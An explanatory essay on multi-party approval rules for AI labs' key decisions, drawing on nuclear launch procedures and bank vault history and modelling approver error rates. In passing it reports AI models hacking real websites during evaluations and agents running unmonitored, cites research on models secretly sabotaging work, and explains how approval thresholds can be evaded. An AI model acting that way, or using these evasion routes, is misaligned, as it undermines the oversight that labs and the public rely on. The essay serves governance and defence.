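# Multi-Party Authorization Rules for AI Labs

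## What these rules are and whom they restrain

A multi-party authorization rule lets an act go ahead only after two or more authorized people have each approved it. Banks use such rules for vaults, and armed forces use them for nuclear weapons. Current proposals borrow from the nuclear case to apply such rules to the most consequential decisions at leading AI labs, such as starting a large training run, copying a model or deploying a new system.

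### How a Minuteman launch works

The Minuteman is a US nuclear missile that sits in an underground silo. Two officers in a buried launch control center oversee ten of them, and only the president can order a launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the crew of one center, Delta One, would have carried out a launch order. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the loudspeaker. The officers check that the message is authentic, then unlock a safe and take out two launch keys, one each. Each officer puts a key into a separate console. The commander reads out the codes, and the deputy verifies and repeats each character. Then they turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both at once.

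All of that produces a single vote. According to *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, the missiles launch only after a second authority, either another launch control center or an airborne command post, votes to agree. The whole sequence takes less than five minutes.

The current missile, the Minuteman III, works in much the same way. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article based on interviews with launch staff, the missile must first receive an enabling code, a step one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The two crew members then turn a key and three launch switches at the same moment, and two separate crews must do this before a missile can launch.

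A center can also try to stop a launch, which matters if another crew attempts an unauthorized one. If the launch is authorized, several centers acting together can override the one trying to stop it. An officer who refuses to turn a key therefore withholds one center's vote, but other centers can still supply the two votes a launch needs.

According to Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, officers slept on shift for years in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force tolerated it. Blair also says that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, already dialed in on a panel inside the launch center. The Air Force told Congress that no such code was ever in use. In response, Blair cites a 1973 Air Force technical manual that lists 00000000 as the normal setting.

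In 1977, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, wanted to let one officer nap on duty so that it could save money with a smaller crew force. To make up for relaxing the rule on crews, it took the enabling code out of the launch centers and arranged to send it only with a launch order. The two officers in a bunker could no longer unlock their missiles on their own. The change replaced a habit that people broke with hardware that they could not get around, and it moved control from the crew to whoever sends the code.

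### Safes before missiles

Two-person control is older than the Cold War. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons research lab, traces it to the people who moved and stored gold. Pedersen also reduces the design of any such control to three questions: what threatens the asset, how the control counters that threat, and how the people who operate it keep their own access from being misused.

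A robbery in 1855 shows what happens when the third answer is weak. Three firms were sending gold worth £12,000, roughly £1.2 million in 2016 money, from London to Paris. The railway company locked it in safes that needed two different keys, and kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Edward Ager, a career criminal, got a wax impression of the London key from an accomplice inside the company. He made an impression of the Folkestone key himself, because a railway employee kept it in an unlocked cupboard. The thieves then opened the safes with copied keys. Bank officials in France discovered the theft only when they weighed the boxes and found one about forty pounds underweight.

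Banks then adopted the idea, at first mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A customer who rented a safe-deposit box held the only key to it, and after hours, reaching the box also required the company's vault key. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants were "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight." The committee worried that a company whose attendants did this could not defend itself if a customer reported a loss.

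Two later robberies show the limits of requiring a second keyholder. In 1983, thieves at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow knew from an insider which two guards each held part of the vault combination. They poured liquid accelerant over both guards and took three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, robbers held the family of one Northern Bank official and kidnapped the wife of another, and the two men, who both had vault keys, let them in. Requiring two people stops one bad actor but does much less against someone who can frighten both, and Pedersen leaves open whether any known practice would work against such a person. Screening the keyholders leaves a similar problem, since somebody has to vouch for whoever does the screening.

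### The terms

The asset at an AI lab is usually digital. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes those weights. Internal deployment means using a model inside the lab that built it, often before public release and sometimes without one. Theft is harder to notice than it was in 1855, when a box could be weighed, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

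Two-person control, the oldest form of multi-party authorization, means that no one may reach or use an asset without a second authorized person. A quorum rule is more general. It names a group of n people who may approve and requires approval from k of them. Engineers write this as k-of-n, so a vault that opens for any two of five managers has a 2-of-5 quorum. Split-key custody divides a cryptographic key among several holders, often by a mathematical method called secret sharing, so that no single holder can use it.

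People often confuse two-person control with separation of duties, a related rule that gives different steps of one task to different people. For example, one employee requests a payment and another releases it. Two-person control puts two people on the same step.

An approver is a person whose consent the rule requires. Leadership here means the chief executive and the few people who can hire, dismiss and set policy at a lab. An emergency override is a procedure that lets someone act without the usual approvals and leaves a record for others to review later.

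### Protecting the lab, or protecting everyone else from it

Pedersen's first question, about the threat, has two very different answers at an AI lab. The threat may be a thief or a rogue employee, such as a spy who wants the weights or an engineer who starts a training run that nobody approved. A rule against that threat protects the lab. But the threat may also be the lab's leadership, in which case the rule protects everyone else. For example, a chief executive might want a private copy of a model with its safeguards removed, or might order a training run that the lab has publicly promised not to start.

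The same rule can restrain only a lab's employees or its leaders as well, depending mostly on who controls the approvers. Suppose a lab requires two senior engineers to approve any copy of its weights. An engineer acting alone cannot get a copy, but the chief executive can get one by asking two engineers whose jobs depend on their answer. If they refuse, the chief executive can appoint two others or rewrite the policy. An auditor who checked only for signatures would then find two valid approvals and nothing wrong.

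Nuclear two-person control serves the first purpose only. The Air Force's stated aim, quoted in Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018), is that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. The two-person rule divides the ability among many people and leaves the authority where it was, which in the United States is with the president alone. This makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it does not make the president more likely to hesitate.

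Other parts of the nuclear launch system are also designed to keep refusals from stopping an ordered launch. Wiese describes the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens everyone with access to nuclear weapons and removes both people who might launch without an order and those "less likely to turn keys when ordered." Several launch centers can also override one that objects. This makes sense for a deterrent, but a lab that copied the silo procedure to restrain its own chief executive would be adopting a system designed to carry out the chief executive's orders.

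Pedersen mentions several better precedents for the second purpose. The early Roman Republic elected two chief magistrates so that each would keep the other from becoming an autocrat, and James Madison defended the division of powers in the US Constitution on similar grounds. Those arrangements divide authority itself. Their record is mixed, since Julius Caesar and Augustus each began by sharing power in a group of three and ended up ruling alone. The safe-deposit box is perhaps a more practical example. The renter's key restrained the company that owned the vault because the renter did not work for the company, but that restraint ended once customers let the attendants hold both keys.

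### How many people a lab's leaders still need

Most of the multi-party rules now in force, at AI labs as in missile silos, serve only the first purpose. For a long time this mattered less because leaders could do little alone. Lewis and Tertrais make this point even about nuclear launches, where an order has to pass through a series of people. At least one submarine captain has indicated he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a peacetime launch order. Lewis and Tertrais give this little weight, since military discipline would lead people to carry out most orders.

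Staff at an AI lab have had a stronger version of the same check. They are civilians who can find other work, and a lab could not build a leading model without many of them. Any of them could refuse a task, leak it to the press or a regulator, or quit, and if enough did, the work would stop. This check needed no written policy, and it applied to the leadership as much as to anyone else.

AI systems now do a large part of that work. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 金融界. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds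 itself*, published in June, gave a multiple of eight, but that was relative to average output from 2021 to 2025, so the two multiples can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Who leads the work is a better measure of control than who writes the code, because an engineer who directs an AI agent can still decline to direct it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and based it on ratings by its own models. If the estimate is right, people still led about three quarters of the research in August.

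Later evidence suggests that the shift has continued, though outsiders can see little of that evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI has doubled the pace of overall capabilities progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues that it already has. Cotra's argument rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems and had deep access to the company for this work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also reported that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Cotra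 works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

None of these figures counts the people whose cooperation a leader would need for a particular act, which is the number that matters here. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) has slightly more relevant figures. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. That might give staff more power to object, but they cannot refuse to take part in something they have not noticed, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

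Software fills some of that gap. Anthropic screens every action its agents take on its main internal platform before the action goes ahead. Reuters reported that in August the screen blocked about one in every 47,000 decisions, out of more than a billion, which comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. This protects against an agent that misbehaves, but not against the people who decide what the screen should block.

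If the trend continues, the informal check will rest with the people a lab still employs once AI systems do most of its research. There may be few of them, and leadership will have chosen who stays. Anthropic's hiring has already begun to change in this direction. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical posts make up a smaller share of it than before, and that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment than on technical expertise. That kind of autonomy may help a person run a team of agents unsupervised, but it doesn't necessarily make them willing to refuse a direct request from the chief executive, and labs don't hire for that willingness.

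## Choosing which decisions need several approvals

Requiring human approval for even a thousandth of the agent decisions that Anthropic's software screens in a month would produce about a million requests, so an approval rule has to be limited to a short list of decisions. One sensible test is whether anyone could undo a mistake. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a board use a simple majority for lower-risk decisions it can reverse, such as adopting a new way of testing models, and a supermajority for decisions it may not be able to reverse, such as deploying a newly trained model.

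Six decisions are serious candidates for requiring several approvals: starting a large training run, making or using a guardrail-free model (one without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests), deploying a model inside the lab, releasing a model, changing the document that sets a model's behavior, and changing the approval rule itself.

### Starting a large training run

Before a training run starts, approvers have only a plan to judge. They would want to know how much computation the run will use, which existing model it starts from, where the data comes from, what the lab expects the result to be able to do, and whether the lab's security is good enough for a model that capable. Refusing costs the least at this stage because the lab hasn't yet spent the money that will make everyone want to use the model. There is also no model yet for anyone to steal or misuse.

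Hastings-Woodhouse sets out this decision in detail for an unusual setting, in which the US government has taken over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks) and runs it as one project. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do that. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to block the project's main decisions. Before pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board would vote again after pre-training, before internal deployment, and whenever the project wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing resources.

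This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, so they can't go ahead if the evidence is inconclusive. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far beyond those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A single government project could accept pauses more easily than a private lab, because it would have no domestic competitor to overtake it. A lab that adopted the same standard alone would face constant pressure to relax it.

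Stopping a run would take far fewer people than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could have a run halted by going to one designated contact. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. A missile launch works in nearly the opposite way, because one objecting center can't stop it. Pauses longer than about an hour would need more senior approval, which limits the damage a saboteur could do by repeatedly halting runs. The board would settle any dispute about whether to resume.

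Even after the plan is approved, someone can change the data that goes into the model. To guard against spies, insiders and others who might secretly alter a model's behavior, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend multi-party authorization for any modification to a training dataset and for updates to the software that filters out malicious data. The approver of such a change only needs to check that it does what its author says and that the data came from its recorded source.

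### Where to draw the compute line

Labs run many small training jobs to tune settings, test components and find bugs. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board concentrate on the largest model, since training and using it carries the greatest risk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It similarly suggests that projects using a lot of compute could need sign-off from more people and a deeper review, because large runs are more likely to produce a powerful model without guardrails, or one with a hidden loyalty that nobody else can detect.

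Neither proposal gives a number, so suppose a lab requires approval for any run that uses at least 5% of its weekly compute. At most 20 such runs fit in a week, or 10 if half the compute goes to serving customers and small experiments. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raises the maximum from 20 to 200. If the approvers have 40 hours a week between them, they can spend two hours on each of 20 runs, but only 12 minutes on each of 200.

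The compute threshold for approval is easy to avoid. Training can stop and resume from a saved copy, so an engineer can split a 5% run into ten pieces of 0.5%, and none of them needs approval unless the lab adds up compute by project. Even then, the engineer could file the pieces under different projects or spread them over several weeks.

| How someone arranges the same training | Largest run in any week | What the lab has to add up to catch it |
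|---|---|---|
| One run of 5% | 5% | Nothing |
| Ten runs of 0.5% in one project | 0.5% | All runs in the project that week |
| Ten runs of 0.5%, one after another, under ten project names | 0.5% | All runs that week that build on the same model |
| One run of 0.5% a week for ten weeks | 0.5% | All compute spent on the model since its last approval |

The last of these totals catches all four arrangements because it is tracked by model, regardless of the label. It requires a reliable record of which model each run started from, so people who want to avoid approval must not keep that record.

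A percentage threshold also rises as the lab gets more compute. If the lab doubles its compute, a run that used to take 5% takes 2.5% and no longer needs approval, though the model it produces is just as capable. Adding a fixed compute threshold would fix that. Another approach is to measure growth over the previous model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 the labs' safety policies called for new tests after a set increase in "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms. The trigger was a doubling at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold one at Google DeepMind.

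### Making or using a guardrail-free model

No compute threshold will catch every dangerous run. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can take a tiny fraction of the compute that built it. Forethought points out that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. A lab therefore needs a rule that covers runs of any size, based on what they are meant to produce.

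Researchers often have good reasons to want such a model. For instance, they may need a version that doesn't refuse requests in order to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Approvers would ask who will use it, for which test, whether the ordinary version would do, and when the team will delete it. By denying a request, they could keep one person from having a capable private assistant that would help with anything.

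Forethought considers senior executives the biggest threat here, since they may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. It suggests that labs could allow the use of guardrail-free models only through a logged and monitored interface, require several people to approve their use, or not train such models at all. The first two work well together. A logged interface also prevents users from copying the weights, and someone with a copy can remove the guardrails elsewhere.

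The rule has to cover using a model with fewer guardrails as well as creating one. Some guardrails are separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and staff can leave those off without retraining the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. A version with fewer guardrails can also be an ordinary product. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and limited the less restricted form to vetted users. For a product like that, approvers would mostly decide who gets onto the list of vetted users and who can add to it.

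### Deploying a model inside the lab

The most developed proposal on internal use is in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. The paper describes two risks. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could sabotage the research it is helping with, including the training of its successors, or a few people at a lab could gain enormous power from a model that outsiders don't know exists.

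Stix and colleagues propose separating the people who test a model from the people who decide whether the lab may use it. An Internal Deployment Team of staff would test the model, set technical limits on its use and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether to allow its use and, if so, write the policy on who may use it and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts for the board because they have fewer conflicts of interest, and suggest government officials once models become a national security concern.

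After the vote, the board could review usage every day and recheck permissions after a near miss, and access would narrow as models became more capable. For the technical limits, Stix and colleagues suggest that labs borrow from nuclear two-person control and the multi-party authorization that cloud computing companies offer. They also want security strong enough that no employee could run large fine-tuning jobs unmonitored.

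Approvers need to be asked about a specific use of a model, such as letting it change training code without review. They would find it harder to say no if asked only "Is this model safe to use?", because a lab stands to gain so much from a better model. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve some internal purposes and reject others. The board would also approve a plan for automated research that limits how much authority AI systems have and how far they can speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, keeping up could take 30 times as many hours of human review, or more. Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic, so the limit on speed may be the only one of these conditions that approvers could keep checking.

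### Why a rule on release alone misses much

A board that voted only on public releases would never have reviewed Anthropic's "Model 2." When the company disclosed the model in August 2026, it had no plan to release it and was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic was already using Model 2 heavily inside the company to write software and automate engineering, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported.

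The model was also particularly good at the work that matters most inside a lab. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On a broader index of capabilities it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Because its lead was so much larger on research, thezvi guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal research, but also considers it possible that the company thought it too dangerous to release.

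Internal use of a model can go wrong without any release. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the same report, agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. A model that helps build its successor can also pass on its faults, and if approvers are consulted only about the successor's release, nobody would have asked them whether the earlier model should help build it.

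Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. Such a review is a multi-party authorization rule only if named people can withhold consent and staff can't use the model until those people give it.

The same gap affects regulation. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could include internal use in most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts they examined, though only under certain interpretations.

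### Releasing a model

Before a release, approvers look at test results and ask whether the safeguards will hold against millions of users, some of them hostile. They also need to know that the lab is releasing the same model it tested, because an insider could otherwise get a harmless model approved and then swap in another. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize each production deployment and that someone independently verify that the model matches the approved saved copy. A log would record who approved the deployment, what tests the lab ran and how the lab intended the model to behave.

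A lab can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Publishing weights should therefore be among the decisions that need the largest majority.

Refusing a release isn't always the cautious choice, however. Forethought worries most that a few people will have powerful AI that nobody else has. It recommends sharing most capabilities widely, and giving trusted outsiders such as auditors and government bodies access to those too dangerous for the public. If approvers block a release while the lab's staff go on using the model, they widen the gap between the lab and everyone else. When approvers judge a model too dangerous to release, they should therefore decide at the same time who inside the lab may still use it and who outside may examine it.

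### Changing the document that sets a model's behavior

Labs write documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave, and then train the models to follow them. One edit can change the behavior of every copy of a model, and a harmful edit can look reasonable. In a scenario that Forethought describes, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to follow ethical constraints as well as the law, but management successfully argues that this would hurt productivity. The lab ends up with an AI workforce that will carry out any legal instruction, including harmful ones that lawmakers haven't thought to ban.

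Approvers could have refused that change. They would ask whom the model obeys when instructions conflict, and whether the edit gives leadership anything it couldn't get from the model before. Forethought suggests some rules that a change shouldn't weaken. Models should refuse to help anyone get around the lab's security or insert hidden loyalties, and they shouldn't help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. A lab could require several approvals for edits to clauses like these and log the rest, so that approvers don't spend time on wording changes.

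Approvers need to see test results as well as the document's text. Forethought recommends testing both the document and the models on a very large number of unusual cases, since a clause that reads well may fail in a situation nobody imagined. It also warns against training models to follow what a document's writers meant, because the writers may have intentions that other readers can't see.

### Changing the approval rule

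Anyone who can edit the approval rule can avoid the approvals required for all of the decisions above. Raising the compute threshold from 5% to 50% would exempt almost every run, and so would a narrower definition of "training run". An approver would ask whether the change would exempt anything that now needs approval, and whether someone is proposing it because of a recent refusal. By refusing, approvers could stop leadership from changing how the lab counts votes to reverse a vote it had lost. Amending the rule should therefore require approval at least as strict as for the most serious decision it covers, whoever has the power to amend it.

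Hastings-Woodhouse's test of reversibility works badly for changes to reporting requirements, which the paper lists among the lower-risk decisions that a simple majority could settle. The board could restore a dropped requirement later, but in the meantime it might approve an irreversible step because it never received a report that would have worried it. A simple majority can safely tighten reporting requirements, but it shouldn't be able to loosen them.

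### When legitimate and illegitimate research look alike

The most serious practical objection is that approvers often can't tell a good request from a bad one. A researcher testing whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty may have to build a model that has one, and someone who wanted to keep such a model would file the same request. Refusing every such request would stop some of the lab's most useful safety research, and approving them all would only add delay.

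Forethought concedes that it is hard to write restrictions that stop the bad uses of AI without making it much less useful for the good ones. It mainly recommends allowing ambiguous work by default but logging it, then reviewing the logs carefully and comparing them with each person's official duties. A single request is hard to judge alone, but a log shows who asked, how often, and what they did with the result. For example, making a guardrail-free model every month may be part of an evaluation team member's job, but an executive with no research duties who requests one should have to explain why.

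Logging only works if somebody reads the logs. Anthropic ran evaluations in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. As thezvi points out, the company did not notice until it did a large retrospective review, begun after similar trouble at OpenAI. The logs did let the review find the problem, but only after a delay. Late discovery may be tolerable for a small experiment that the lab can delete, but it doesn't help once someone has copied a model or trained its successor, so the largest and least reversible projects still need sign-off beforehand.

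Forethought also suggests that labs train models to decline ambiguous research unless several people have explicitly approved it. This would restore some of the check on executives that a lab loses when AI replaces staff who could object. But anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to train that refusal away, so the safeguard depends on the rules for guardrail-free models and for the document that sets model behavior.

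Forethought also wants different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI can do all of the work. This would prevent one person from directing a model's creation from start to finish, and a bad request that looked innocent to one team might look odd to the next. This seems likely to hold up better than Forethought's April 2025 recommendation that several people review all the code used in development, because AI at Anthropic now writes far more code than people could read.

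Requiring several approvals slows research down. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the security measures they recommend significantly reduce productivity, which keeps companies from adopting them. Forethought adds a political reason to limit the slowdown. A leader who wants to remove a safeguard needs an excuse, and a real slowdown is a good one.

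## Setting how many people must agree

Each approver a lab adds to a rule slows down every good request and adds another chance to stop a bad one. The delay is easy to measure, but the added protection is harder to estimate. It is usually smaller than multiplying the approvers' individual error rates would suggest, because approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a second approver adds

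Suppose each approver accepts a bad request with probability q = 0.1. If approvers judge the request independently, the probability that all of them accept it is q², or 0.01, for two approvers, 0.001 for three, and 0.00001 for five.

An error rate of one in ten is a reasonable starting point. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated how often a worker at a nuclear plant misses a colleague's error. They put the rate at 0.1 for routine checks with a checklist, 0.2 for routine checks without one, 0.05 for unusual checks, which make people more alert, and 0.01 when the checker takes measurements. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects. They also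 assumed that the checker could see the error without interpreting anything. This is rarely true for approvers at an AI lab, so their q may be well above 0.1.

If these estimates are roughly right, one approver who reruns a key test is worth as much as two independent approvers who only read the paperwork.

### When approvers make the same mistakes

Two approvers who read the same summary and trust the same colleague will often be wrong about the same requests. The correlation r measures how far their mistakes go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The probability that both accept a bad request is then:

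q² + r·q(1 − q)

With r = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the total is 0.055. Adding the second approver cuts the risk by a little less than half, whereas a fully independent second approver would cut it by a factor of ten.

Nuclear engineers use an equivalent formula. If one person has already failed, the next person's chance of failing is a + (1 − a)q, where a is the degree of dependence and corresponds to r. At a = 50%, which Swain and Guttmann call high dependence, that chance is 0.55. Multiplying it by the first person's 0.1 chance of failing again gives a 0.055 chance that both fail. They recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers and giving no credit for a third checker in routine work. Later checkers don't expect to find anything wrong and may see the job as "make-work."

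Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment in which experienced inspectors at an electronics plant checked for defects in several rounds. They found 45% of the defects in the first round and about 15% more in each of the next two, for a total of about 75%. Three independent rounds as good as the first would have found 83%. The inspectors found far fewer defects in later rounds, and almost none after the sixth. The inspectors knew it was an experiment and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to do worse in ordinary work.

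The 50% was never measured. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its dependence values, and that the field has used them unchanged for over four decades. Their own estimates of a, based on the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. With q = 0.1, the chance that two approvers both fail would then be between 0.028 and 0.1. This evidence is also thin, because each estimate relies on one or two cases where both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions in a pair, whereas a lab needs to know about two different people.

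A correlation between two people also doesn't settle what happens with five. For that, it helps to split the errors by cause. Suppose a share b of errors comes from something that misleads everyone, such as a falsified test result, and the rest are independent. Then k approvers all accept a bad request with a probability of about:

b·q + ((1 − b)q)^k

Extra approvers shrink only the second term. The table shows the result for q = 0.1.

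| Approvers, all of whom must agree | No shared errors | 10% of errors shared | 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

When approvers share 30% of their errors, going from two approvers to five lowers the risk only from 0.035 to 0.030. Keeping two approvers and cutting the shared errors to 10% lowers it to 0.018. A lab can reduce shared errors by giving approvers separate evidence on the same question. For example, one could read the requester's report while the other talks to the people who ran the tests. Giving each approver a different question does not help in the same way, because if only one of them looks at security, a security flaw gets past with probability 0.1, however many others sign.

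Pressure from leadership also acts like a shared error. If there is a 20% chance that the chief executive can talk or frighten every approver into accepting a bad request, the request has at least a 20% chance of passing, whether the rule requires two approvals or ten.

Nuclear analysts distrust very small products of probabilities for similar reasons. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) report in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that US guidance suggests not putting the chance of a whole series of human failures below about 0.00001 without a justification, because an event as ordinary as a heart attack might defeat every defense at once. Five independent approvers in the running example reach exactly that figure. The paper lists causes of joint failure, including a wrong picture of the situation shared by the whole crew, a heavy workload throughout an accident,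 and a poor safety culture. It also objects to applying the minimum mechanically, since this can give an accident scenario with two or three chances to recover the same score as one with four or five, and doesn't show a plant how to improve its practices. Someone designing an approval rule who calculates a very small figure has good reason to look for the shared cause that the calculation left out.

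### Reaching enough people

If a rule requires everyone in a group to agree, one unreachable person can block a request. If each person can be reached with probability p, the chance of reaching at least k of n people is the sum of C(n, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n − i) from i = k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. If each person wrongly accepts a bad request with probability q, replacing p with q gives the chance that at least k of the n accept it. The table uses p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 and assumes that people are independent. The last column also assumes that all n people review the request.

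| Rule | Chance of reaching enough approvers | Chance that a bad request gets enough approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 1% |
| 2-of-3 | 97% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 59% | 0.001% |

A 3-of-5 rule does better than a 2-of-2 rule in both columns, though it takes more people's time. A 5-of-5 rule is much stricter in theory, but shared errors would remove most of that strictness. It would also fail to assemble its approvers about four times in ten, and staff who couldn't get an answer would soon look for a way around it. A public holiday, a company retreat or a network outage can make all five approvers unavailable at once, so at least one should work in a different place.

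The 90% also depends on how long the requester can wait. Few people answer within ten minutes at night, but most do within two days, and a large training run can usually wait two days. Nuclear planners can't wait that long. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, describes a proposal by three scientists that the president should need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession to order a nuclear strike. If nobody could reach those two within a reasonable time, the president could decide alone. Wellerstein sees one advantage in such a fallback, since an enemy would gain little by cutting off the people whose consent the rule requires. At a lab, though, the requester may be the one who benefits from the fallback, and a chief executive could trigger it by asking at 3 a.m. A lab's rule should therefore make the requester wait when people don't answer.

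Wellerstein notes that small groups may be more prone to groupthink, while people in large groups may stop taking individual responsibility and the process may become unworkable. A 1975 proposal would have required approval from a majority of a committee of about a dozen members of Congress, and Wellerstein worries that merely asking so many people could set off a crisis.

### Asking until someone agrees

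A bad request is much more likely to be approved if the requester can choose whom to ask. Suppose a lab has 20 people entitled to approve requests, any two of whom are enough, and each wrongly accepts a bad request one time in ten. A requester who asks all 20 has a 61% chance of getting at least two approvals for a bad request. To an auditor, this would still look like two-person approval.

Approvers with different views make this worse. If 30% of errors were common to everyone, the figure would fall to about 43%, because people who make the same mistakes also tend to refuse the same requests. A lab that tries to make its approvers independent therefore also has to stop requesters from choosing among them.

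Something similar has happened in medical research, where an institutional review board (IRB) must approve many experiments on people. In the United States, a company can hire an independent board to do this. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, had invented a medical device and sent the same study of it to three such boards. Two asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. An employee of one called the study "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The third judged it "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. It had not checked a false claim that the regulator had already cleared the device, though searching a public database would have raised doubts. Medical Device Daily reported that a congressional committee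 had asked for the test partly to find out whether researchers were "IRB shopping", or picking boards for speed and low cost.

The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it an application for a trial involving invasive surgery. Kutz pointed out that the fake board could also have approved the fake device. Similarly, a chief executive who can appoint approvers could choose people who will approve the chief executive's own requests.

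Naming two approvers in advance for each kind of request brings the 61% back down to 1%, or to 5.5% in the correlated case. But people can then predict who the approvers will be and try to influence them beforehand. In Pedersen's history, the Brink's-Mat robbers knew which two guards to threaten. Software could instead draw two approvers at random for each request, which makes them harder to target in advance, provided the requester doesn't control the draw. But some of those chosen may know little about the subject.

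Random assignment still fails if the requester can withdraw a refused request and draw again. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, so ten attempts have a nearly 10% chance, and about 69 have a 50% chance. A refused request should therefore go back to the same people, with their reasons for refusing and a statement of what has changed. The lab also has to recognize the same request under a new name, which it could do by comparing which model the request involves and what the requester would be able to do with that model.

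Under a 3-of-5 rule, a request can go ahead even if two people refuse it, perhaps before they have finished writing down their reasons. Letting any refusal block the request would prevent this, and the request could still pass with up to two people absent. But if each of the five approvers independently refuses 5% of good requests by mistake, together they would block about 23% of them. A reasonable compromise is for a refusal to suspend the approvals already given until the people who gave them have read the objection and voted again.

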